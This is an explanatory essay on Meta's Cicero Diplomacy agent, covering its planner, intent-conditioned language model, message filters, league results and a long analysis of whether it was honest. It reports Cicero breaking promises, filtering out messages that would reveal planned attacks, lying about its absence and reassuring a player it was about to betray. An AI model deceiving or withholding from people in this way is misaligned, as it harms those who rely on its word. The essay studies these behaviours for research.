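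If Cicero has made a promise that people keep 95% of the time, keeping it is 19 times as likely as breaking it under the anchor. Cicero will break the promise if the gain exceeds 0.003 × ln 19, or about 0.009, which is 0.9% of the total score. Diplodocus, with λ at 0.0001, would break it for a gain one-thirtieth as large. Cicero's own play is more closely tied to human play than Diplodocus's, but the tie is still weak. The researchers note that this tie makes Cicero prefer orders that fit its conversations when several options have similar values.

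### Turning a plan into a message

The planner gives the language model an *intent*, a set of planned actions for Cicero and for the player it is writing to. Cicero's part of the intent is always the action it currently plans to play. The researchers chose this to make Cicero as honest and as good at coordinating as possible, though *AI Deception* (2023) argues that it deceived other players anyway.

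Cicero chooses the recipient's part differently, because it is often a request. It considers only actions that are at least a tenth as likely as the recipient's most likely action, both in the piKL prediction and in a model of what people discuss in such conversations. Among these, it picks the one with the highest expected score for itself. The chosen action usually helps Cicero and is one the recipient might plausibly agree to. A model of human play fills in the orders for later turns, which are too uncertain to plan in detail.

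The language model has 2.7 billion parameters. Its input is the intent, the board, the past orders, the messages and a player rating. Cicero always sets the rating to the highest of five classes so that the model writes like a good player. In one position, the researchers had Cicero, as England, write to France with different intents. Cicero asked France for support when the intent was to take Belgium with French help, and offered support when the intent was to let France have Belgium.

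Another model predicts whether a person would write to a given player at that moment. Used alone, it would make Cicero send too few messages, because the top 5% of players send almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average. The researchers therefore added rules, such as having Cicero try to write to any player with whom it plans to cooperate, and to everyone at the start of each turn in the first two years.

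Cicero recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and it plays the latest plan at the end of the turn. Generating a message takes 10 to 30 seconds, even with a separate machine for each conversation.

### Message filters

The language model makes mistakes that could lose Cicero an ally, so the program checks every message before sending it. Sixteen classifiers look for nonsense. The researchers trained them on real messages and corrupted copies, made for example by replacing the name of a country, masking words and having a weak model fill the gaps, or deleting earlier messages so that the reply no longer made sense. Each classifier learned to tell real messages from corrupted ones, and the program blocks a message if any classifier flags it. On 362 messages that experts had labelled, the filter caught 83% of the nonsense. In live games it rejected 53% of the language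 model's messages.

Another filter checks whether a message fits the plan. It uses an imitation model to estimate the probability of Cicero's planned orders before and after adding the message to the conversation, and rejects the message if that probability drops by more than 0.005. If Cicero plans to move to Belgium but drafts a message saying its army will stay at home, the probability of the move falls and the filter discards the draft. In a test on 1,013 messages, the filter caught 13 of the 20 that contradicted the plan (65%) and also rejected 24% of the others.

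The language model may also reveal too much, since it writes from Cicero's real plan. If Cicero is about to attack Germany, an honest message to Germany could ruin the attack. The program therefore generates eight messages and calculates how each would change the recipient's likely orders. It then estimates the score Cicero would get by carrying out its plan against those orders. When the best and worst estimates differ by at least 0.007, or by a factor of at least 1.1, it discards the three worst messages and chooses among the rest at random. Experts who compared accepted and rejected messages preferred the accepted ones in 62% of the cases where they had a preference, modestly above the 50% expected by chance.

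This filter evaluates a message by its effect on the recipient's orders, not by whether it is true. It changes what Cicero says about its plan but not the plan itself.

Simpler rules block insults, repetitions and about a hundred words and phrases on subjects that Cicero has no information about, such as time zones and previous games. Some errors still get through. Playing Austria in a test game, Cicero asked Italy to move to Venice. It later wrote that it was not a fan of the move, and Italy pointed out that Cicero had suggested it.

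### Learning to connect messages with plans

The researchers had records of 125,261 games from webDiplomacy. Of these, 40,408 included messages, almost 13 million in total. To teach the language model to write from an intent, they needed the intent behind each message, which the records don't contain.

Players' final orders are a poor substitute, because a player may have lied or changed plans later in the turn. In one of the researchers' examples, England asks whether France would like support for its army in Belgium. France replies that the army is moving to Holland, and England agrees to support that move. The final orders fit the end of the conversation, but England's question was about supporting an army that stayed in Belgium.

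The researchers trained another model to predict both players' orders from a conversation. To label a message, they cut off the conversation right after it and added two invented messages in which the players told each other they had entered the orders just discussed. The model then predicted what the two would do if they had just agreed on the message's content. For England's question, it predicted that the army would stay in Belgium with English support.

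Meta's researchers tested the labels on 194 messages they had labelled by hand. A basic version of the model included the right orders in 77% of its predictions. Starting from a model that had already learned to write Diplomacy messages raised this to 87%, adding the invented agreement raised it to 93%, and leaving out turns in which players had probably lied raised it to 97%.

With these labels, the language model learned to write the messages people wrote, given their apparent intent. During play, the planner supplies the intent instead. The language model still imitates people, but it can express better plans than the people it learned from usually had.

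### Self-play without conversation

Cicero's planner also needs a value network that can estimate how a game among humans who talk to each other will end. About 100,000 recorded results are too few to train it, because each result gives little information about any one position in the game. Self-play can supply more games, but having the language model write the hundreds of messages in each realistic game would take far too much computation.

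The researchers avoided this by using one joint anchor for all seven players. This model learned from human games to predict everyone's orders together, without access to their messages. If Germany and France often agree in private on an attack, the records contain many turns in which German support matches a French move, and the joint anchor learns that the two orders go together.

Separate anchors would lose this information. They would record that France attacks the Ruhr half the time and that Germany supports that attack half the time. Matched and mismatched orders would then seem equally likely from human players, and self-play would underestimate how dangerous two allies can be. To estimate a position's value, the program only needs a prediction of what people tend to do after talking, which the joint anchor provides.

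The planning method, which the researchers call CoShar piKL, gives a combination of orders $a$ for all seven players a probability

$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \tau(a)\,\exp\Big(\sum_i \frac{Q_i(a_i)}{\lambda}\Big)$$

where $\tau(a)$ is the joint anchor's probability for the whole combination and $Q_i(a_i)$ is player $i$'s expected score from its own part. With 35 options for each of seven players, there are about 64 billion combinations. The program therefore approximates the formula with 100 samples per turn, at λ = 0.03, and trains a policy network and a value network on the results. The anchor stays fixed throughout, as it does in Diplodocus.

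The researchers compared value networks by giving each to an agent that played against six imitation agents that coordinated their orders. The agent scored 55% with Cicero's value network and 47% with one trained by Diplodocus's method, which treats players as independent. Against agents that did not coordinate, it scored 22% with Cicero's network and 26% with the other. So the joint anchor helps if the other players make agreements, as people do in the full game.

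The joint anchor reflects what usually follows from talks in a given position, but not what the players in a particular game have promised each other. During a real game, the anchor that takes messages as input supplies some of that information, but only for the current turn's orders. The value network takes no messages as input.

### How good the messages were

Two expert players rated messages from three versions of the language model in 126 positions. All three had learned from the same human conversations. The figures are for messages before filtering.

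| Language model reads | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | Better than an average person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

Giving the model both the board and the intent raised the number of messages that experts judged to fit the plan from 96 to 117 out of 126. Without that information, the model could only infer Cicero's plan from the conversation. The experts were members of the research team and had chosen interesting positions for the test, but they didn't know which version had written each message.

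### Forty games online

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league on webDiplomacy. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and games ended after the 1908 game year with sum-of-squares scoring. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. The second figure follows from the first, because the seven scores in each game add up to 100%. An equal share would be 14.3%, so Cicero scored about 1.8 times that.

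Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, placing fourth out of 46 according to the supplement's table of scores. Of the three people above it, one averaged 35% over 11 games, and the other two played four games and two games. Among the 19 participants with at least five games, Cicero came second. Some human players may still be stronger. In Diplodocus's tournament, the standard error was about 4 points over 50 games, so Cicero's average is probably uncertain by at least that much.

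The players were anonymous, and the researchers didn't tell them which games included a bot until afterwards. The website said only in general terms that it took part in AI research. The researchers expected people to treat a known bot differently, since players in earlier no-press experiments had tried to find the agent and attack it. No player voiced suspicion in a message during the games, though one wondered after a game whether one of Cicero's accounts was a bot.

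The short turns probably helped Cicero pass as human, because rushed people also contradict themselves and have little time to question a strange message. The researchers suspect that longer negotiations, in which players discuss their plans in more detail, would be harder for Cicero.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested Cicero under different conditions, in 24 games where players knew that a bot was present and had ten minutes per turn. Players became fairly good at spotting it. Their score, which penalizes both missed bots and false accusations and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end.

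Cicero won 20 of these 24 games, which the researchers take as a strong sign of superhuman strategy. But the number of wins overstates how much stronger Cicero was than the people, because each game had only two to four people and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if it had been only as good as the people. The copies also shared the same habits, which may have made it easier for them to work together. Cicero was still clearly strong, since with each of the seven countries it averaged more centers than the people who played that country.

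### How much the talking helped

Cicero's results reflect both good planning and the ability to talk, and the league games alone can't separate the two effects. The researchers tried to separate them in simulation by having one version of Cicero play against six imitation agents that could also talk.

| Version of Cicero | Score among six imitation agents |
|---|---|
| Standard | 32.0% |
| Sends no messages | 13.7% |
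| No intents and no filters | 35.5% |
| No nonsense filters | 35.8% |
| About four times as many messages | 50.4% |

Cicero did much worse when it sent no messages, but the quality of its messages made no visible difference. Removing the intents and filters even seemed to help, because Cicero then sent more messages. The researchers explain that in human games, people who write many friendly messages to each other also tend to act as friends. The imitation agents had learned this correlation and were friendly to anyone who wrote to them often. Sending more messages hardly mattered among six copies of Cicero, which plan as well as imitate. These simulations therefore provide little evidence about how the quality of messages affects people.

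The orders in the league games are more informative. The researchers counted how many support orders per game, to or from Cicero, matched the move they were meant to support. The count was 2.6 for the orders Cicero gave, 2.1 for those it had planned before each turn's talks, and 1.6 for those Diplodocus-High would have given in the same positions. So talking helped Cicero coordinate. But the other players in these games reached 3.5, which fits poorly with the claim in Meta's announcement that people often favored working with Cicero over other humans.

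Wongkamjan and colleagues also found that language played a small role. They ran 180 games, each among seven copies of Cicero, three of which could send messages. The best form of communication added an average of 0.2 centers (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. In their games with people, they asked all players to enter their planned orders before talks began, and counted a suggestion as persuasive if a player adopted it without having already planned it. People adopted 21.1% of suggestions from other people and 10.9% of those from Cicero. Part of this gap may reflect distrust of Cicero, which many players had recognised as a bot. This was not a factor in Meta's league games.

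*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), which lets general language models play without any training on the game, concludes from these results that special training in communication may matter less than researchers had thought. The results do suggest that Cicero owed most of its score to planning. But the planner itself depends on reading people's messages, and an agent that persuades poorly may still gain a lot from understanding what its neighbours tell it. Games among copies of Cicero are a poor test of this, because one copy can easily predict another's next move without any messages.

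### Trust beyond the current turn

Cicero models the effect of a message only on the orders for the current turn. Its designers acknowledge that it doesn't model how a conversation might change a relationship over the rest of the game. An intent can't represent goals such as winning someone's confidence, finding out what they know or explaining an earlier move, although the language model sometimes writes messages with these goals because people do.

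The same gap affects Cicero's decisions about its promises. Suppose Cicero, playing France, has promised England to stay out of the Channel and is considering entering it. The value network takes the board and the recent orders as input, so its estimate can reflect people's tendency to fight back when attacked. But it would give the resulting position the same value if France had never promised anything. Once England complains, the anchor takes the complaint as input and Cicero can predict a hostile response, but it doesn't count this loss of trust when deciding whether to keep its promise.

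## Honesty, promises and betrayal in Cicero's play

Suppose England asks France whether the French fleet is going to the Channel. If France plans to send it elsewhere and says so, the answer is sincere. If France later changes its plan and moves the fleet to the Channel, it breaks a promise, even though it told the truth at the time. France could also withhold its plan by talking about Russia instead, without saying anything false. Or it could try to make England believe something untrue, either by lying or by making true but misleading statements.

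Cicero's designers and critics disagree about whether it is honest, partly because they mean different things by the word. The design mainly ensures that Cicero is sincere, and only about the current turn's orders.

### Sincerity and the truthful subset

Cicero's language model writes messages based on Cicero's current plan. Those messages are sincere only if the model learned from examples in which players' messages matched their plans, and human players' messages don't always do so. If a player writes that his army is going to Holland and then attacks Belgium, that example would teach the model to talk about Holland when Cicero plans to attack Belgium.

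This is why the model that labelled each message with an intent learned only from turns in which players had probably told the truth. Nobody had recorded who lied, so the researchers looked for turns that were likely to provoke a complaint. The supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* defines a turn's "lie score" as

$$L(s_t, D_t) = \max_{i,j} \sum_{m \in M} P_{i \to j}(m \mid s_{t+1}, D_t)$$

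Here $D_t$ is the turn's conversation, $s_{t+1}$ is the position at the start of the next turn, and $M$ is a list of messages such as "you lied to me last turn". $P_{i \to j}(m \mid s_{t+1}, D_t)$ is the probability that an earlier language model assigns to player $i$ now sending message $m$ to player $j$. The researchers left out the 5% of turns with the highest scores. The score can't separate lies from changes of mind, because victims complain about both.

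Meta's researchers left out the turns in which players lied only when training the labelling model. Cicero's language model still learned from the liars' messages, but with new labels. The player who wrote about Holland and attacked Belgium now appeared in the data with Holland as his intent, so the model learned from his lie as if it were honest.

This method covers only what an intent can express, and Cicero's planner chooses only the current turn's orders. The filter for contradictions rejected about 19% of drafts in live games, but it checks them only against Cicero's own orders for the current turn. When Cicero writes about a lasting alliance, another player's motives or its own past, it has no plan for the message to match.

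### Promises, silence and misleading

Cicero can drop a promised move whenever it recalculates its plan. Its expected score contains no penalty for breaking a promise, so when keeping one has no strategic benefit, only the weak penalty for departing from human play favors doing so. Cicero also has no rule that makes it tell an ally when its plan changes, and the model that decides when to send a message doesn't take the plan as input.

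The value filter makes Cicero less candid because it discards draft messages that would lead the recipient to hurt Cicero's plan. The designers compare this to rock-paper-scissors, where a player who honestly announces "rock" will lose. They set the filter to act about 15% of the time.

No part of Cicero has the explicit aim of making someone believe something false, and an intent couldn't express that aim because it lists only orders. But the filter favors messages that lead the recipient to expect whatever suits Cicero, and sometimes that expectation will be false. This selection is fairly weak, since most drafts pass the filter. Cicero's requests can have a similar effect, because it chooses them to help its own plan. If it plans to attack a city, it may well suggest that the defender leave.

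### A sincere conversation that ends in an attack

Suppose Cicero is playing Germany in autumn and has an army in the Ruhr, and its ally France has one in neighbouring Belgium. Cicero plans to pull back to Munich, which gives it an expected score of 0.21. An attack on Belgium would fail against the French army and give Cicero an expected score of 0.18.

Cicero truthfully tells France that its army is going to Munich. France answers that it can then move its own army from Belgium to Picardy to help protect Brest from the English.

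Cicero now recalculates. Belgium will be empty, so moving there would capture a center and raise the expected score to 0.24. If people keep this kind of promise 95% of the time, the anchor lowers the attack's value by only 0.009, while the gain over going to Munich is 0.03, so Cicero switches its plan to Belgium.

Cicero may tell England about the new plan, also truthfully. If it writes to France again, the value filter compares eight drafts. A draft that admitted the attack would keep the French army at home and cut the value of Cicero's plan from 0.24 to 0.18. That difference is well above the filter's threshold of 0.007, so if only one of the eight drafts contained the warning, it would be among the three that the filter drops. Cicero might instead remark that England has a fleet near Brest, which is true and makes France more likely to leave. When the turn ends, Cicero takes Belgium.

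Every message was sincere when Cicero sent it. But France's player lost a center by believing the messages, and would probably not agree that Cicero had been honest.

### The charge of deception

In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the researchers write that they made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", although dishonesty is common in the game. That sentence stood out to Peter Park, a postdoctoral fellow at MIT, according to Courthouse News.

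Mike Lewis, one of the researchers, wrote on Twitter that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab" but sometimes changes its mind, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*. The team said much the same in a Reddit Q&A, posting as MetaAI_Official, and added that the best players rarely lie, because lying destroys the trust they have built.

In *AI Deception*, Park, Simon Goldstein and colleagues conclude that Cicero was "an expert liar". They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others in order to achieve something other than telling the truth. By this definition, a system can deceive without having beliefs or intentions. They also hold that honest commitment requires the speaker to be honest when making the commitment and then to keep it.

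Two of their examples are broken agreements. Playing France, Cicero agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, but soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. Playing Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When Russia asked why, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to betray it. Cicero's design allows both breaches because its plans can change at any time. Its answer to Russia is weak evidence of why it attacked, because the language model receives the planned orders without the calculation behind them.

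Cicero's servers once failed for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, Cicero said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues call this a bald-faced lie that may have helped Cicero by making it seem human. More likely, the language model had no information about its absence and repeated the kind of excuse people give. The designers had blocked certain phrases to prevent such inventions, but this one got through. Players in the league already mistook Cicero for a person, because the researchers hadn't told them they were playing against an AI.

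In the remaining example, Cicero was playing France and arranged with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there, and once England was convinced, it told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated and argue that a change of mind can't explain it, because Cicero made the promise after planning the attack.

Cicero arranged the attack with Germany before it reassured England, so a later change of plan can't explain the deception. But Cicero's planner works out orders for the current turn only, so it can't have devised a false alliance to benefit Cicero several turns later. The reassurance more likely came from the language model, which takes all of Cicero's conversations as input. People who have just arranged an attack with Germany probably tend to reassure England, and the model imitates how people play.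 A promise to help if someone invades may also concern a later turn, where the language model relies on predictions of human play. If this is what happened, Cicero was imitating human treachery, and nothing in the message would have triggered the value filter. England was misled whatever the cause, but confirming this explanation would require knowing the intent behind each message.

Park and colleagues conclude that AI systems can unexpectedly learn to deceive even when people try to make them honest. Cicero only partly supports this conclusion. Its designers deliberately let it change plans and filter out disclosures that would hurt its position, and much of the behaviour was therefore neither learned nor unexpected. Cicero is better evidence that a system can follow a narrow rule of honesty and still do things that most people would call dishonest.

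Meta did not contest the claims about deception when Agence France-Presse asked about them, according to the Taipei Times (2024). It said that Cicero was "purely a research project" and that it had no plans to use the work in its products. *we need to talk about cicero*, a later LessWrong post, criticizes Meta's original article for flagging none of the incidents. The article does say, in general terms, that Cicero occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans.

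### Counting broken promises

Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to measure how often Cicero broke its word in their 24 games between people and copies of Cicero. A few examples can't show this, and neither can the phrase "largely honest". Their program used the messages to identify the moves a player had promised, then compared those moves with the player's final orders. Agreeing to another player's proposal counted as a promise, and changing plans without telling the other player counted as breaking it, whatever the reason.

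| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% |
| People to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| People to people | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

The researchers conclude that people are more deceptive than Cicero. But Cicero wrote almost twice as many messages, about 205 per seat in each game compared with 107 for people. Cicero and people broke nearly the same number of commitments per seat, about 1.3 and 1.4 a game. The study doesn't report the share of promises that each side broke, which would be the most useful figure.

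The program also made many mistakes. In a check of about 4,800 messages, it found 20 of the 28 broken commitments that experts had identified and raised 19 false alarms. It could detect only promises about specific moves, so it missed a human Italy's false agreement to an alliance with Turkey in one game, and it would probably have missed the promise to defend England. The count therefore covers the kind of statement that Cicero's design does most to keep consistent with its plans.

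People marked 14.4% of the messages they received from Cicero as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people. In a survey after the games, people agreed in 45% of responses that human players communicated transparently, and in only 17% that the AI players did. But people were poor at detecting lies. Of the 162 messages from other people that they suspected were lies, only five were. Many had recognised Cicero as a bot, which may have made them more suspicious of it.

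Players also marked their own lies, which made up about 5% of their messages to Cicero and 2% of those to other people. The researchers suggest that players lied to Cicero more because they believed it wouldn't hold a grudge.

Human players, like Cicero, can be sincere and then break their word. In a sample of about 1,600 messages from human players, experts judged 16 deceptive, but the senders had marked only three of these as lies. In one case, England told Germany that its army would hold London and marked the message as truthful, then moved the army to Edinburgh. Players may sometimes have marked their messages dishonestly, but the researchers also found people who were honest at first and later decided to break their word.

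Jonathan May, one of the study's co-authors, is more critical of Cicero than these numbers suggest. In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, he says that Cicero's messages repeat what Diplomacy players have said before and don't reflect what it is doing. This may fairly describe its talk about relationships, but it is harder to reconcile with the low count of broken commitments, or with the finding by Cicero's designers that 93% of its unfiltered messages fitted its plan.

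### Later studies of deception in Diplomacy

In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, general language models with no special training for the game broke 60% to 78% of their promises to support another player or join an attack. They kept promises to defend or stay neutral more often. The researchers suggest that the models kept promises that were easy to keep and broke those that most limited their options. These figures are shares of promises, so they can't be compared with the shares of messages in the table above.

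Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, used Cicero's value function to detect human lies. Suppose player $j$ asks player $i$ to play $\hat a_i$ and promises to play $\hat a_j$ in return, while $i$ had planned $a_i$ and $j$ really plans $a_j$. With $u_i$ and $u_j$ as the two players' expected scores, the researchers calculate

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{bait} &= u_i(\hat a_i, \hat a_j) - u_i(a_i, \hat a_j)\\
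\text{switch} &= u_i(\hat a_i, \hat a_j) - u_i(\hat a_i, a_j)\\
\text{edge} &= u_j(\hat a_i, a_j) - u_j(a_i, a_j)
\end{aligned}$$

The bait is what the victim expects to gain by accepting the deceiver's offer, the switch is what the victim loses if the deceiver breaks the promise, and the edge is what the deceiver gains if the victim accepts. A classifier combined these numbers with the wording of each message. In a test on 1,000 messages, 80 of which were lies, about 95% of the messages it flagged were lies.

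Cicero's value filter calculates a quantity much like the edge. If Cicero had suggested that France leave Belgium after deciding to attack, its edge would have been 0.24 − 0.18 = 0.06. An honest bargain can also give the proposer a large edge, so the edge alone doesn't show deception. The switch measures the harm to the other player, which Cicero doesn't weigh when it chooses a message.

Definitions of deception based on effects, such as Park and colleagues', would probably count some of this filtering as deception. A 2025 survey also called *AI Deception* bases its definition on signalling theory, which biologists use to study animal deception. A definition that requires an intention to mislead would exclude most of Cicero's behaviour, or at least make it very hard to classify. Much of the disagreement between Meta and its critics is about which definition to use, and more transcripts would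 not settle that.

### Which human norms?

*Should I Trust You?* draws on twelve games in which people marked 842 of their 17,289 messages (about 5%) as lies. The researchers classed 286 of the lies as deceptive moves, 28 as feigned loyalty, 27 as false excuses and 24 as withheld information. A model that imitated these players perfectly would lie about as often as they did, and in the same situations. Making the imitation more accurate would not make the model more honest than people, and might improve the timing of its betrayals.

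Cicero's sincerity about its current orders comes partly from imitating human players, but it also depends on the designers' decisions to relabel the human messages and to make the language model write from Cicero's real plan. Imitation helped because the labelling model could only learn what messages meant from players whose words usually matched their moves.

Cicero's designers were also responsible for much of its reticence. Cicero explicitly predicts how the recipient will respond to each draft message, and its designers added the filter that uses these predictions. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* nevertheless cites Cicero as a system that learned to hide information without an explicit model of its opponent.

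In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (2022), Kramár, Eccles and colleagues took a different approach from Cicero's designers and gave Diplomacy agents a protocol for agreeing on moves through binding contracts. Because the agents can't break these contracts, they don't need to value keeping their word. People playing ordinary Diplomacy have no binding contracts, so they depend on reputation, resentment and the threat of revenge to hold each other to agreements.

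In Diplomacy, "human norms" covers several things that conflict. Players usually keep their promises but break some when they gain by it. They resent being betrayed, and they lie to a bot more readily than to each other. An agent can learn to predict all of this, but it can't both betray people as often as they betray each other and treat them as they want to be treated, so someone has to choose which norms it follows. Cicero's designers chose to make it sincere about its current orders, but let it keep or break promises mostly according to its expected score. With the same game records, they could instead have subtracted something like the lie score from the value of Cicero's own orders. That would probably have made it a more reliable ally, though its results might have been worse.

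## Whether human norms entered Cicero's goals

When Cicero chooses its orders, it adds a small bonus for human-like play to the score it expects. Human habits therefore affect both its predictions and the formula it uses to choose actions. Whether that makes them one of its goals depends on the definition of "goal", a word researchers use in at least three senses.

### Three senses of "goal"

A goal can be the *designers' reward*, the signal that an agent's designers set for it to maximize. Many researchers start from the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximizing the expected total of a reward (*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that the preferences behind a reward often belong to a designer, who may observe more than the learning agent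 does. Cicero's reward is its share of the final score. Its designers also wanted it to be honest and to get on with people, but they pursued those aims through the structure of the program rather than the reward.

A goal can also be an agent's *choice objective*, the quantity it maximizes when it picks an action. Economists call this a utility function. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) traces the idea to theorems in decision theory, which show that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain consistency rules acts as if maximizing expected utility. Cicero's choice objective is its expected score plus the bonus.

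Finally, a goal can be a *persistent aim*, an outcome that the agent keeps steering toward when circumstances change. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) requires an agent to change its behaviour when its actions start to have different effects. A robot hand that compensates for a weakened gripper does this, but a thermostat would keep switching its heater on even if the heater began to blow cold air.

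*Two notions of a goal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly distinguishes success metrics, which measure how valuable a state is, from target states, which an agent's actions aim to bring about. Someone may learn to seek out ice cream because eating it triggers a reward signal in the brain. The ice cream is then the target state, and the value that the signal conveys is the success metric. According to the post, the two are easy to confuse because the utility functions of economic theory serve as both.

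Persistent aims are hard to identify because almost anything can be described as having one. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) gives the example of a rock, which we could describe as having the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed asking whether such a description is useful. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that goal-directedness isn't an objective measure and only reflects how well a formal model fits a system.

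They also ask how to tell one goal from a more finely specified version of it. This matters for Cicero because "keep promises" and "keep promises in situations where people usually keep them" lead to the same orders in most positions. We can tell them apart only in positions where people usually break their word.

### Where human data enters Cicero

Human data can shape what an agent expects (belief), which actions it considers (option set), how it carries out a plan (means) or what it counts in favor of an action (end). Human data enters Cicero in six main places.

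| Place | What the human data does there | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of other players | Shows what people tend to do after a given conversation | Belief |
| Value network | Supplies the assumption that play will continue in a human-like way | Belief |
| Shortlist of 35 sets of orders | Removes most orders that people would hardly ever give | Option set |
| Requests to other players | Limits them to actions people would plausibly discuss | Option set |
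| The term λ ln τ(a) in Cicero's own choice | Favors orders that people would give | Disputed |
| Messages | Supplies the wording, and helps decide when to write and which drafts to discard | Means |

The game score depends only on how many supply centers each player holds, so it uses no human data.

The value network is the least obvious of these cases, because it learned from self-play in which every player stayed close to the human anchor. It was still trained only to predict points. The supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* gives the training formula in full, and the formula contains no penalty for unusual play. Human habits therefore affect the network's estimate of how many points a position will lead to, through the assumption about how players will act next, without making human-like play a goal.

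That assumption also covers Cicero's own later turns. The self-play that trained the network used an anchor strength of 0.03, ten times the value Cicero uses when choosing its orders. Cicero's estimates therefore rest on a slightly inaccurate forecast of its own behaviour, in which it later plays more like a person than it actually does.

The shortlist affects Cicero's conduct more than its modest role suggests, because Cicero can't choose an order that isn't on it, however much the order would gain. Similarly, people who never think of reading a friend's diary don't have to weigh the benefits. But the shortlist leaves out brilliant moves as well as treacherous ones, and betrayal is common enough in Diplomacy that it will often be on the list.

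In its messages, Cicero follows human norms almost entirely as a means to its goals. At the start of a game, for instance, the program inserts two messages written by Diplomacy experts into the language model's input so that its first message will copy their style. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs of messages, participants preferred the version with these examples 73% of the time. In one of the examples, Austria tells Germany that it always likes to see Germany do well. The examples make Cicero's opening messages friendlier, but the objective it uses to make choices doesn't reward friendliness.

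### The price of an unusual order

This leaves the term in Cicero's own choice. Cicero picks the orders with the highest value of $u(a) + \lambda \ln \tau(a)$, so it prefers an unusual action $a$ to a usual action $b$ only if

$$u(a) - u(b) > \lambda \ln\frac{\tau(b)}{\tau(a)}$$

The right-hand side is the penalty for departing from human play, in the same units as $u$. These units are shares of the total score, since the value network's last step, according to the supplement, turns its output into seven shares that add up to one. A penalty of 0.01 is therefore one percentage point of the total score.

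With λ = 0.003, the prices are as follows.

| How often people choose the usual action | How often they choose the unusual one | Gain needed to choose the unusual one |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 0.009 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.014 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.021 |
| Almost always | One time in a million | 0.041 |

The penalty is logarithmic, so making an action ten times rarer adds only about 0.007 to it. The penalty for an order that one person in a million would give is less than five times the penalty for an order that one person in twenty would give.

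A single center is usually worth more than this near the end of a game. In the earlier example, the game stops with four survivors on 14, 10, 6 and 4 centers. Taking one more center from the runner-up would raise the leader's score by 0.065, or the last-place player's score by 0.028. Either gain is enough to justify an order that only one person in a thousand would give.

Small losses can add up, though. A league game had at most 16 turns with negotiation. If Cicero could gain just under 0.009 every turn by departing from a choice people make 95% of the time, and it declined each time, it would lose about 0.14 over the game, as much as an equal share of the total score. Real games won't offer such a gain every turn, so the actual loss must be far lower.

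The penalty for breaking a 95% habit also varies. It is 0.088 on the first turn, when Cicero's λ is ten times higher. In later turns, Cicero adjusts the λ values in its predictions according to how uncertain the position is, but it is unclear from the supplement whether this also applies to its own choice. If it does, the penalty would fall to about 0.002 in positions with very little uncertainty and double when the estimated scores have a standard deviation of 0.1.

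The penalty for breaking a promise also depends on how many ways there are to keep it, because the anchor assigns probabilities to complete sets of orders, not to promises. Suppose people keep a promise 95% of the time, using ten different sets of orders equally often, and break it the other 5% of the time, always with the same set. Each way of keeping the promise then has a probability of 9.5%, less than twice that of the betrayal, and the penalty for breaking it drops from 0.009 to 0.002.

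### A weak goal or a tool for winning

The argument for calling conformity a goal is that it is part of what Cicero maximizes. For a planner that settles on one definite action, the KL divergence from the anchor is exactly $-\ln \tau(a)$, so Cicero's rule is the full piKL objective, score minus penalty, applied to definite plans. Expected score and human-likeness both count in that objective, with different weights. A goal can have a small weight and still be a goal, just as someone who would turn down nine dollars to keep a promise, but not ten, still places some value on keeping it.

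The term can also make Cicero choose an action that it estimates will score lower. If breaking a promise would gain 0.005 and people keep such promises 95% of the time, Cicero keeps it, whereas an agent that conformed only to gain points would break it.

The opposing argument is that Cicero's designers used conformity only as a means of winning games against people. They gave the conformity term a low weight so that Cicero could depart from the usual human action when that action was poor. Their earlier paper on Diplodocus, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, argues that the best policy in a cooperative setting should be close to a best response to human play, rather than an imitation of it. If the term had lowered Cicero's scores, they would presumably have removed it.

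This is probably true, but it describes the designers' motives. Parents may teach a child to be polite because politeness helps people get jobs, and the child may grow up to value politeness anyway. *Two notions of a goal* treats instrumental goals as steps a planning agent identifies because they help it reach something else. Cicero's planner never works out whether conformity helps. It applies the term every turn and would keep doing so even in a game where conformity lost points, because only the designers could drop it.

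A better objection is that the term $\ln \tau(a)$ might represent a belief about which action is best. Suppose the value network scores an attack at 0.240 and a retreat at 0.235, but 95% of people in this position retreat. The network makes mistakes, and experienced players may have noticed a danger that it missed. Statisticians also add the logarithm of a prior probability when they combine what they already knew with new evidence. On this reading, Cicero follows people because they may be right.

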